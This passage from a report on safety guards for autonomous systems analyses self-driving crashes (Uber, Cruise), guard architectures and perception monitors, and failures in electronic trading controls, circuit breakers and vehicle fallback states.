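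Designers therefore usually keep machine-learning outputs away from the guard. This keeps the guard independent but limits the information it can use. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier guard that uses laser measurements to detect obstacles. Simple geometry guarantees that it will detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the maximum speed at which the car can still stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. But the guard cannot identify which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked beside its path.

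They solve this by letting the guard use lane markings found by the car's neural network. They show that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, which the guard protects. The guard must not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault could then cause errors in both. With the lane information, the guard brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

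The team ran 60 simulations, ten for each of three designs in two situations. In all of them, the researchers made the neural network miss a stationary obstacle:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs crashed | 10 of 10 finished the route |
| Original guard | no crashes, none finished | 1 of 10 finished |
| Guard with lane information | no crashes, none finished | 7 of 10 finished |

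When there was an obstacle in their lane, none of the guarded cars could finish, because the simulation ended when they stopped. In a separate test with a different simulator, the guard reported the missed obstacle to the planner and let it plan again. The planner found a way past in 29 of 39 runs.

This is a real improvement in usefulness, but the conditions were easy. The obstacles did not move, the sensors worked, the weather was clear, there was no other traffic, and the lane markings were assumed to be correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, so relying on it adds no new kind of failure.

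That argument is weaker when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time without a guard, and the lane fault misleads the guard half the time. By the paper's formulas, the chance of a crash when both fail is 10% with the original guard, about 50% with the new one and 91% with no guard. Whether the added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues call it, depends on how often both fail at once. In their experiment, one neural network produced both outputs from the same sensors. Their definition of independence rules out one output feeding into the other but allows a shared source, so low sun could plausibly corrupt both.

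### When safeguards demand opposite actions

A system with several guards can face dangers that call for conflicting responses. An aircraft near the ground may have to climb to avoid a hill but descend to avoid another aircraft. In a barrier filter, such a conflict leaves the optimisation problem without a solution. If one constraint requires a car to brake at 6 m/s² or more to avoid a wall, and another allows no more than 3 m/s² because of the lorry behind, no command satisfies both. The designer has to specify in advance what the car should do in that case.

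One approach is to build a single guard that handles all the dangers together. The Air Force's Auto ICAS combines ground and midair collision avoidance, so it can avoid another aircraft without flying into the ground. A combined guard produces better responses, but Hobbs and colleagues say it greatly increases cost and development time.

The other approach keeps the guards separate and adds a component that decides which one takes priority. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, the family of software behind the Tulsa simulations, deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify each guard separately and add new ones more easily, but the ranking component needs especially careful checking. The aircraft may also break a less important limit, for example by crossing into forbidden airspace to avoid a mountain. That is usually the right choice, but people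 have to make it in advance, when they set the priorities, because there will be no time to ask them in flight.

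## When the system misreads its surroundings

A guard checks commands against a model of the surroundings, so it can approve a harmful command if the model is wrong. If a car's perception software misses a pedestrian, even a fully verified braking rule will treat the road as clear.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system's picture of its surroundings into two parts. The *local model* records what is currently around the system, such as lanes, vehicles and people. The *domain model* describes how those things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. Engineers can usually write a good enough domain model for a guard and check it by conventional means. The local model is much harder to check because the system has no correct version on board to compare it with.

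Some guards need very little from the local model. For example, an uncrewed aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, called a geofence. Its guard needs only the aircraft's own position, which a conventional navigation system supplies, and a conventional guidance system can turn the aircraft back at the boundary. This check still works if the AI flying the aircraft mistakes a cloud for a mountain.

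A car's guard has to find other road users, and developers generally rely on machine learning for that. Designers can sometimes avoid this need by changing the system's task. For example, a driverless shuttle has to recognise pedestrians on a public road but not on its own isolated track.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor faults.

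The car, a Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph under Uber's experimental software. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path from the label and its earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it could no longer determine which way the object had been moving.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
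|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

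According to the official record, the software predicted several paths for the woman the car struck, but all of them were wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a slightly different account, in which the software never established a trajectory for her.

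Once the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was supposed to use that second to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

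The pause probably made less difference than the earlier errors. By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 m away when the software recognised the emergency. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so even without the pause the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within the same limits. A guard that relied on the predicted paths would not have braked then, because those paths showed nothing in the car's way.

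The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the pause, let braking build up faster, and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber reported that in a simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also reported no increase in false hard braking, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

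### Eight ways to arrange the guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures that all use AI to perceive the surroundings and to choose actions. In their scheme, an *action guard* is conventional software that checks the chosen actions against a local model built by AI. A *backup guard*, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, has its own conventional sensing and its own simple response.

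| | Architecture | What it adds | What remains unassured | Assured overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and AI actions | Nothing | Everything | No |
| 2 | 1 with a backup guard | Protection that does not depend on AI | Hazards the backup cannot detect or prevent | Yes |
| 3 | 1 with an action guard | A check on planned actions | The local model, which can mislead the AI and the guard together | No |
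| 4 | 1 with both guards | Fewer demands on the backup | As in 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 3, with separate AI perception for the guard | A second local model | Both models, because nothing compares them | No |
| 6 | 3, with two AI perception systems building one model | A chance for one to correct the other | Errors that both make | Weakly |
| 7 | 6 with a backup guard | Fewer demands on the backup than in 4 | As in 2 | Yes |
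| 8 | 7 with several backup guards for different conditions | Responses that suit the conditions better | As in 2, but with fewer gaps | Yes, if the selection of the guard is also assured |

Only the four architectures with a backup guard have strong assurance. In the others, every check depends on AI perception, and nobody can yet justify claiming that perception failures are rare enough. Several published safety checks have this weakness. For example, neither Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is meant to keep a car out of dangerous situations, nor REDriver, which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law, can protect a pedestrian the perception software misses.

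A "yes" in the table applies only to hazards that the backup guard can handle. For the laser-based guard that Bansal and colleagues build on, engineers can calculate the limit. The guard is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 m. The guard will then detect anything at least 40 cm tall at 30 m, which is just far enough for the car in the earlier braking example to stop from 20 m/s. But a person lying on the road may be only 25 cm tall, and the guard is sure to detect them only within 15 m. To stop in that distance, the car can travel at no more than about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. (These values are only for illustration.)

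Stopping for obstacles ahead also addresses only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which existing emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with side collisions at junctions. They give the counterargument that the causes matter little in the last second, because a car can then do little except brake or swerve. That is reasonable for choosing a response, but the guard must first detect a car approaching from the side.

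### Two systems that fail together

Adding a second perception system seems to avoid the problem. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million, so neither needs to be especially reliable on its own.

But two perception systems can share a cause of failure, as a controller and its guard can, because some situations are hard for any system. Let *h* be the share of demands that are hard, *q* the chance that each system fails in a hard case, and *r* the chance that it fails in any other. If the failures are otherwise independent,

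chance that both fail = *hq*² + (1 − *h*)*r*²

Suppose one demand in 50,000 is hard, and each system fails half of the hard demands. Hard demands cause only a tenth of each system's failures, and each system still fails once in 10,000 demands overall. But both now fail together about once in 200,000 demands, which is 500 times the rate found by multiplying their individual failure rates. Nearly all the joint failures come from hard demands, so improving the systems in ordinary conditions would hardly help. Adding a third system of the same quality would only halve the joint failure rate.

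The second system is still worth having, because the pair fails 20 times less often than either system alone. But it is hard to prove how much it helps. Testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below one in 100 million, and redundancy was supposed to make such tests unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can establish only modest confidence in independence. They add that developers seem to keep finding new hard cases, however many they collect.

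Designers can make the two systems less alike. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked motorcycle and estimate where each will go, whereas a second system could just detect solid objects and keep a generous distance from all of them. It might use different sensors, or the same sensors with different software. Designers then have to decide what the car does when the two systems disagree. If it always acts on the more cautious report, it will respond to the false alarms of both. Merging the reports into one model can introduce new errors, as happened when Uber's software switched between its sensors' labels.

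### The Cruise accident of 2023

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a hard case is an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in which a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. They ask whether any test set would have included pedestrians being thrown under the wheels. Training data might well include traffic cones and other objects landing under the wheels, but the software would then have to generalise from those objects to a person.

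In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses the investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct the crash. The pedestrian, whom the taxi tracked throughout, crossed against the signal, passed in front of the taxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predictions for the pedestrian and the other car are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider collisions between other road users |
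| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The taxi stops |
| +1.83 | The taxi starts moving again, with the pedestrian underneath |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over out of traffic after one. A camera on the taxi's left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

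The investigation found that the taxi would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. This assumes an instant reaction, and the taxi took about half a second to react. Since Cruise paid for the investigation, the finding is unlikely to be biased against the company. By contrast, Cruise employees called the demand that the taxi track her through the first collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the company later said that the taxi "unavoidably struck her".

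Being more cautious earlier would not have required such speed. While the pedestrian was crossing in front of it, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that a person stranded in traffic a few feet away is already a warning, and that she might just as easily have run back. A designer could have made the taxi slow down near someone standing in the road without foreseeing this very unusual accident.

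Cruise estimated that the flaw in its collision software could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour a perception design that might cope better with such cases. Most perception software builds a list of objects from each new image. In their design, the software uses its local model to predict what the sensors should detect next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error, which they call a surprise, triggers a slower and more thorough analysis. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, for example, the software might infer that a white lorry, hard to see against the clouds, has moved in front of it, and the car could change lanes as a precaution.

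In San Francisco, the taxi lost track of a pedestrian less than a second after a car had hit her. Software of this kind could have treated that loss of tracking as a reason to brake. But Bloomfield and Rushby expect the design to justify only modest confidence, so they would still want a backup guard.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add a monitor that raises an alarm when an input is *out of distribution*, meaning that it differs too much from the training data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a system needs such detectors but should also monitor its sensor data, the flow of data between components, the network's response time and the conclusions it reaches.

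A detector's alarm threshold determines how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses unfamiliar objects. *ALOOD* (2026), which develops a detector for laser-scanner data, uses a standard measure called FPR-95. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar objects, then measure what share of unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. A score of zero would mean it caught every unfamiliar object.

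Even a perfect score on this measure would not be good enough for a car. As with ground-collision warnings, real cases are so rare that most alarms would be false. If one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. The car could not brake for every alarm, but it might slow down slightly or have another system check.

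Perception software can also fail on familiar things, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. When it misses an object, the planning software receives no warning. *TRIM* (2026) addresses this with a monitor that tracks the detector's internal activity over successive frames, since many failures develop gradually as a view becomes blocked or a sensor degrades. On recorded city driving, it recognised failures better than a matched single-frame monitor. It works with an existing detector without retraining. As with other monitors, setting it to catch more of the missed objects also produces more false alarms.

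Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but uses up the time budget. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) compares the paths that software predicted for other road users with where they actually went, and raises an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. For monitors of this general type, a standard statistical result gives the shortest achievable delay when false alarms are rare:

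delay in checks ≈ ln(average number of checks between false alarms) / *D*

Here *D* measures how much evidence each check provides on average. A monitor that makes ten checks a second, with *D* equal to 0.5, needs about 2.1 seconds to detect a change if it is allowed one false alarm an hour. If it is allowed only one in 1,000 hours, it needs about 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 70 m.

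A monitor that slow could still warn of fog or a dirty sensor in time for the car to slow down. It might also have helped in Tempe, where the woman kept departing from her predicted paths for several seconds, if it had kept its record each time her label changed. It would be far too slow for a pedestrian who steps out 40 m ahead.

### Narrow operating domains

A narrow operational design domain makes perception easier only if it matches the system's actual surroundings. Uber restricted its software to roads mapped in advance but did not design it for people crossing between crosswalks. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day along that stretch of road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

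Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the domain into much narrower "micro-ODDs," each with its own backup guard. In dense traffic, the guard could use forward radar and emergency braking. On a fast road, it could look further ahead with cameras, using conventional image processing, and reduce the car's speed early. A guard designed for one set of conditions should raise fewer false alarms and intervene less abruptly than one that has to work everywhere.

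The car then needs a detector to identify its current domain, and this detector needs high assurance too. If each guard fails once in 10,000 demands but the detector selects the wrong guard once in 1,000, and the wrong guard gives no protection, the detector will cause most failures. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough to do without AI, or with AI that people could reasonably trust. That seems plausible for telling a motorway from a city street, but less plausible for recognising the first patch of ice.

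He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, apply a similar idea to the AI itself. Their system uses a wing-mounted camera to steer an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. They had two neural networks that estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. One is good overall but has a small bias when the aircraft is on one side of the line. The other is better on that side but makes substantial errors far out on the opposite side.

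He and Schumann used simulated runs to map where each network performs well. A monitor on the aircraft uses this map to choose between them, and switches to a conventional fallback if neither is good enough. The monitor relies only on the aircraft's own signals, so a misleading signal could make it choose the wrong network. The demonstration also took place in a flight simulator, and the map's accuracy depends on how accurate the simulation is.

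### The ladder in nuclear plants

Nuclear power stations combine systems of different quality in a way that cars could copy. The *control system* runs the plant efficiently and safely in normal operation. If conditions drift too far, a *limitation system* brings them back while the plant keeps running. If they still exceed a safety limit, a *shutdown system* stops the reactor. Engineers build all three carefully, but the safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which has the highest assurance.

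The limitation system is useful because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive. Suppose the control system lets conditions drift too far ten times a year, and the limitation system corrects 99% of these cases. The plant then needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years instead of ten times a year. If nobody can prove the 99% figure and the true figure is 90%, the plant will shut down once a year. That would be costly, but each shutdown would be just as likely to work. (These figures are only for illustration.)

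In a car, the main AI would take the place of the control system, a different AI used only for safety would act as the limitation system, and conventional emergency braking would be the last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an empty cardboard box in the road. The main AI would recognise the box and drive over it. The emergency brake cannot tell a box from a concrete block, so it would stop the car hard. The safety AI would also treat the box as an unknown obstacle, but would detect it early enough to change lanes, so the emergency brake would not be needed.

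A reactor's shutdown system can rely on conventional instruments that directly measure quantities such as temperature and pressure. But a car's emergency brake has to detect a person in the dark, at a junction or lying on the road, and in each of these cases conventional sensors may be unable to guarantee detection. Where they can't, the car's safety still depends on AI perception, and the most reliable remedy is to drive more slowly or keep the car off that road.

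## Resilience: limits, halts, fallback states and recovery

Every safeguard can fail, so a fast system also needs a way to limit the damage when one does. It has to keep the loss small, reach a stable state and then recover. The earlier formula for the number of actions that get through before a stop also gives a rough estimate of the loss, with harm per second in place of actions per second:

loss ≈ harm per second × (seconds to detect the failure + seconds to stop it)

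If a fault costs $1,000 a second and a person takes five minutes to notice and stop it, the loss is $300,000. An automatic limit that stops it within a second keeps the loss to at most $1,000. Designers can also reduce the harm per second, for example by capping a car's speed or the size of a trade. This calculation is of little use when a single act does all the harm, as when a Patriot battery shoots down a friendly aircraft.

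Electronic markets are the best-documented case, because exchanges record every order and regulators publish detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its systems sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened.

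The system was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before, Knight had been installing new software on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the flag that had once activated it. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

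When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have reached in less than a second at that rate. But the limit was not connected to the router, so nothing happened when the account passed it. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A 7% loss on $2 million would have been $140,000, plus any losses on orders already on their way to the exchanges.

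Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen raised no alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

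Knight's engineers tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the loss without any diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for when to do it.

A second technician could have caught the missed server, as the SEC points out, but such a check protects against only one kind of mistake. A limit connected to the router would have contained this fault and many others that nobody had thought of. Knight had passed up a chance to add one after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that desk's system instead.

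### Warnings and blocks at Citi

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's financial conduct regulator, follows the order through Citi's systems:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
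| Order entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Left after blocks in the order-entry system | $196 billion |
| Left after the first blocks in the trading system | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The order-entry system enforced limits through soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss, and hard blocks, which a trader could not. The order triggered 711 blocks, which the system listed in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader dismissed every soft block without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a final window that gave the total as about $196 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of the order.

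Hard blocks could have stopped the entire order. Citi's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of such an order. The London desk did not, though it had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock. The order averaged about $1.3 billion per stock across 349 stocks, so much of it passed under that limit. Citi later reduced the per-stock limit to $250 million.

The next system reduced the harm per second because it was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. While it was selling, other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. Sales averaged about $100 million a minute, and within five minutes an index of European shares had fallen 4% from its previous close. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled after 14 minutes. Another hour at the same pace would have added about $6 billion in sales. Citi lost $48 million.

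The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts about the order. Another team received only eight of the alerts it should have because its software filtered out the rest, and it sent an email roughly 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

A warning that traders can dismiss works only if they read it. A hard block works regardless, but it also stops legitimate but unusual orders, so firms are tempted to set its threshold very high. Limits can also become outdated. Citi had loosened one of its main controls when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the FCA criticised the bank for not reviewing whether the new level was still effective.

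### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Knight and Citi incidents each involved a mistake by one firm, but in the flash crash, share prices collapsed even though many trading programs did what their designers intended. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

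| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders start selling contracts they had bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7% |
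| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their normal prices |

The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop, because fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands another eleven times within a minute. Each sale would then add twelve contracts to the volume, and 9% of twelve is slightly more than one, so the program's selling could keep growing without any new outside trading. On an earlier occasion, the same fund had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and programs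 that took account of price and time.

The pause came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Many investors leave stop orders, which become active when the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) explains that the exchange's software checks whether pending stop orders would move the price outside a permitted range. For the E-mini, that range was 6 points, or about 0.6%. If the orders would exceed the range, the software suspends trading for a few seconds, during which traders can still enter, change and cancel orders.

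By the time of the pause, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Buyers came back during those five seconds. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, and sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, compared with 35,000 before it. This suggests that the crash had more to do with a shortage of buyers than with the size of the sale.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and recommends more use of short pauses. The timing supports the view that the pause helped, but this was a single event, and the low price might have attracted enough buyers for a recovery without the pause. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

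### When every firm stops at once

A second crisis began as the E-mini was recovering. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left.

Some of the remaining offers were placeholders that firms had never expected anyone to accept, such as an offer to buy at one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes before, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening.

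A fallback that protects one system may be dangerous when thousands of systems use it at once. Robotaxis and power-grid equipment have this problem if every unit responds to a disturbance by switching off.

The halts of 2010 also did not stop trading everywhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling shares, but orders moved to other exchanges, where prices kept falling. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, blames much of the trouble on this lack of coordination among stock exchanges. It had an interest in saying so, but the penny trades are hard to explain otherwise. A market-wide halt existed, but it required the Dow Jones index to fall 10%, and by the SEC's figures the Dow was down 9.16% at 2:47 p.m.

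### What trading rules require

Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, lists the American response. Within about six weeks, exchanges had begun to halt trading in any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. The SEC, which Schapiro chaired, also approved a ban on placeholder offers and adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to an exchange. These controls must "systematically limit the financial exposure" that market access creates (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010).

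The main European rule for firms that use trading algorithms is Regulation 2017/589. The two overlap, but the European rule is more specific about stopping a program that is already misbehaving:

| Control | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits checked before each order | Total credit or capital, price, size, and signs of duplicate orders | Price, value, volume and number of messages |
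| Runaway programs | Covered by the limits above | Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts the program |
| Alerts | Staff must receive trade reports immediately | Within five seconds of the event |
| Kill function | Not specifically required | The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately |
| Yearly check | The chief executive certifies the controls | The firm assesses and validates its own systems |

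Knight's case shows why automatic limits matter more than alerts. At Knight's average rate, an alert after five seconds would have come when the firm already had $12 million in unwanted positions. If someone had then needed a minute to press the kill button, the positions would have reached about $160 million. A 7% loss on them would have been $11 million, about a fortieth of the actual loss.

Knight was already subject to the American rule. Its compliance staff had judged the firm's controls adequate after mainly listing them and confirming that they worked. Nobody had asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Both rules let each firm choose its own limits, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk AI, so a firm can formally comply even if its limit is too high to help.

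Under the European rule, a firm's risk staff must verify an order that its controls have blocked, and a designated person must authorise it, before the firm can send it. This should happen only in exceptional circumstances. A trader acting alone could not have met that requirement by clicking "OK".

Exchanges now apply halts of their own. In the United States, price bands for individual shares have replaced the 10% rule. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes on every exchange. Market-wide halts now depend on the S&P 500. If the index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall happens late in the day. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day.

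The most relevant recent change in Europe is a directive that requires exchanges to be able to halt trading in emergencies as well as after sharp price moves, and to publish how they set the main thresholds. Member states had to adopt it by 29 September 2025. In the United States, exchanges have been planning to trade almost around the clock on weekdays. The price bands and market-wide halts were written for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so the added hours would need separate safeguards.

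### Whether halts calm trading

Trading halts are meant to give people time to check whether a price is real, and to give buyers time to arrive. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even if everyone behaves rationally. In the paper's model, the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold, and therefore more likely to reach it.

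China's experience in January 2016 looks like a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help trigger it. Regulators had introduced a 15-minute halt when a major share index fell 5%, and a halt for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the system's first day. On 7 January it hit both again and closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system after four days of use.

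The two thresholds were very close together, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had a strong reason to do so immediately. But investors were also worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and some of the selling would have happened without the halts.

The American halts worked better in March 2020, when the 7% rule stopped trading on four days and the market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This is encouraging, although many of the members helped to run the system they were judging. The episode also provides little evidence about the magnet effect, because three of the four halts came within about six minutes of the opening. Prices had fallen overnight, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell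 before the threshold was reached.

Thresholds also determine which kinds of fall trigger a halt. In early April 2025 the S&P 500 lost more than 10% in two days, but it never fell 7% in one day during regular trading, so there was no market-wide halt. The lack of a halt seems right, since people had time to think during a two-day fall.

The evidence supports very short pauses triggered by a shortage of buyers, like the one in 2010, more than it supports long halts at a threshold traders can anticipate. For long halts, a wide gap between thresholds probably helps. But the evidence comes from a few extreme days, and on each of those days regulators could observe only what happened with a halt.

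### Where a car can stop

Trading can be halted at almost any point in a market fall, because share prices do not change while nobody is trading, but a car that stops on a motorway is still in the path of the traffic behind it. When a vehicle cannot safely continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Even the best available state has some risk.

| Fallback | What has to keep working | Remaining danger |
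|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Traffic from behind |
| Stop on the shoulder | Brakes, steering, and a view of the lanes to be crossed | Passing traffic, especially for passengers who get out |
| Leave at the next exit | Nearly everything, for several minutes | A second fault on the way |

Reaching a safer place to stop generally requires more of a car that is already faulty. A car that has lost its cameras may be able only to brake in its lane. The right place to stop also depends on the road. If a following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s², they need about 29 m to stop behind a stationary car at 40 km/h, but 135 m at 108 km/h. Most drivers on a city street will see the stopped car in time, but many will not if it is on a freeway just after a bend.

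Waymo's robotaxis have a good crash record on city streets but had problems on freeways in 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several entered a section of freeway closed for construction, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

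These cars were in working order but had reached places where none of the usual fallbacks works well. A car that stops inside a construction zone may block workers and their vehicles, and one that stops before it may be standing in a fast lane. A car cannot turn around unless police arrange it. On a city street, a robotaxi that cannot proceed can usually pull over and wait for help, though this blocks a lane.

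The suspension was itself a form of resilience. Regulators and Waymo stopped service on the roads where the fallback was weakest and kept the rest running, with more than half a million rides a week. A suspension takes hours or days, which is fast enough for a problem that has not yet hurt anyone. This one would have been much harder if Waymo's cars depended on freeways.

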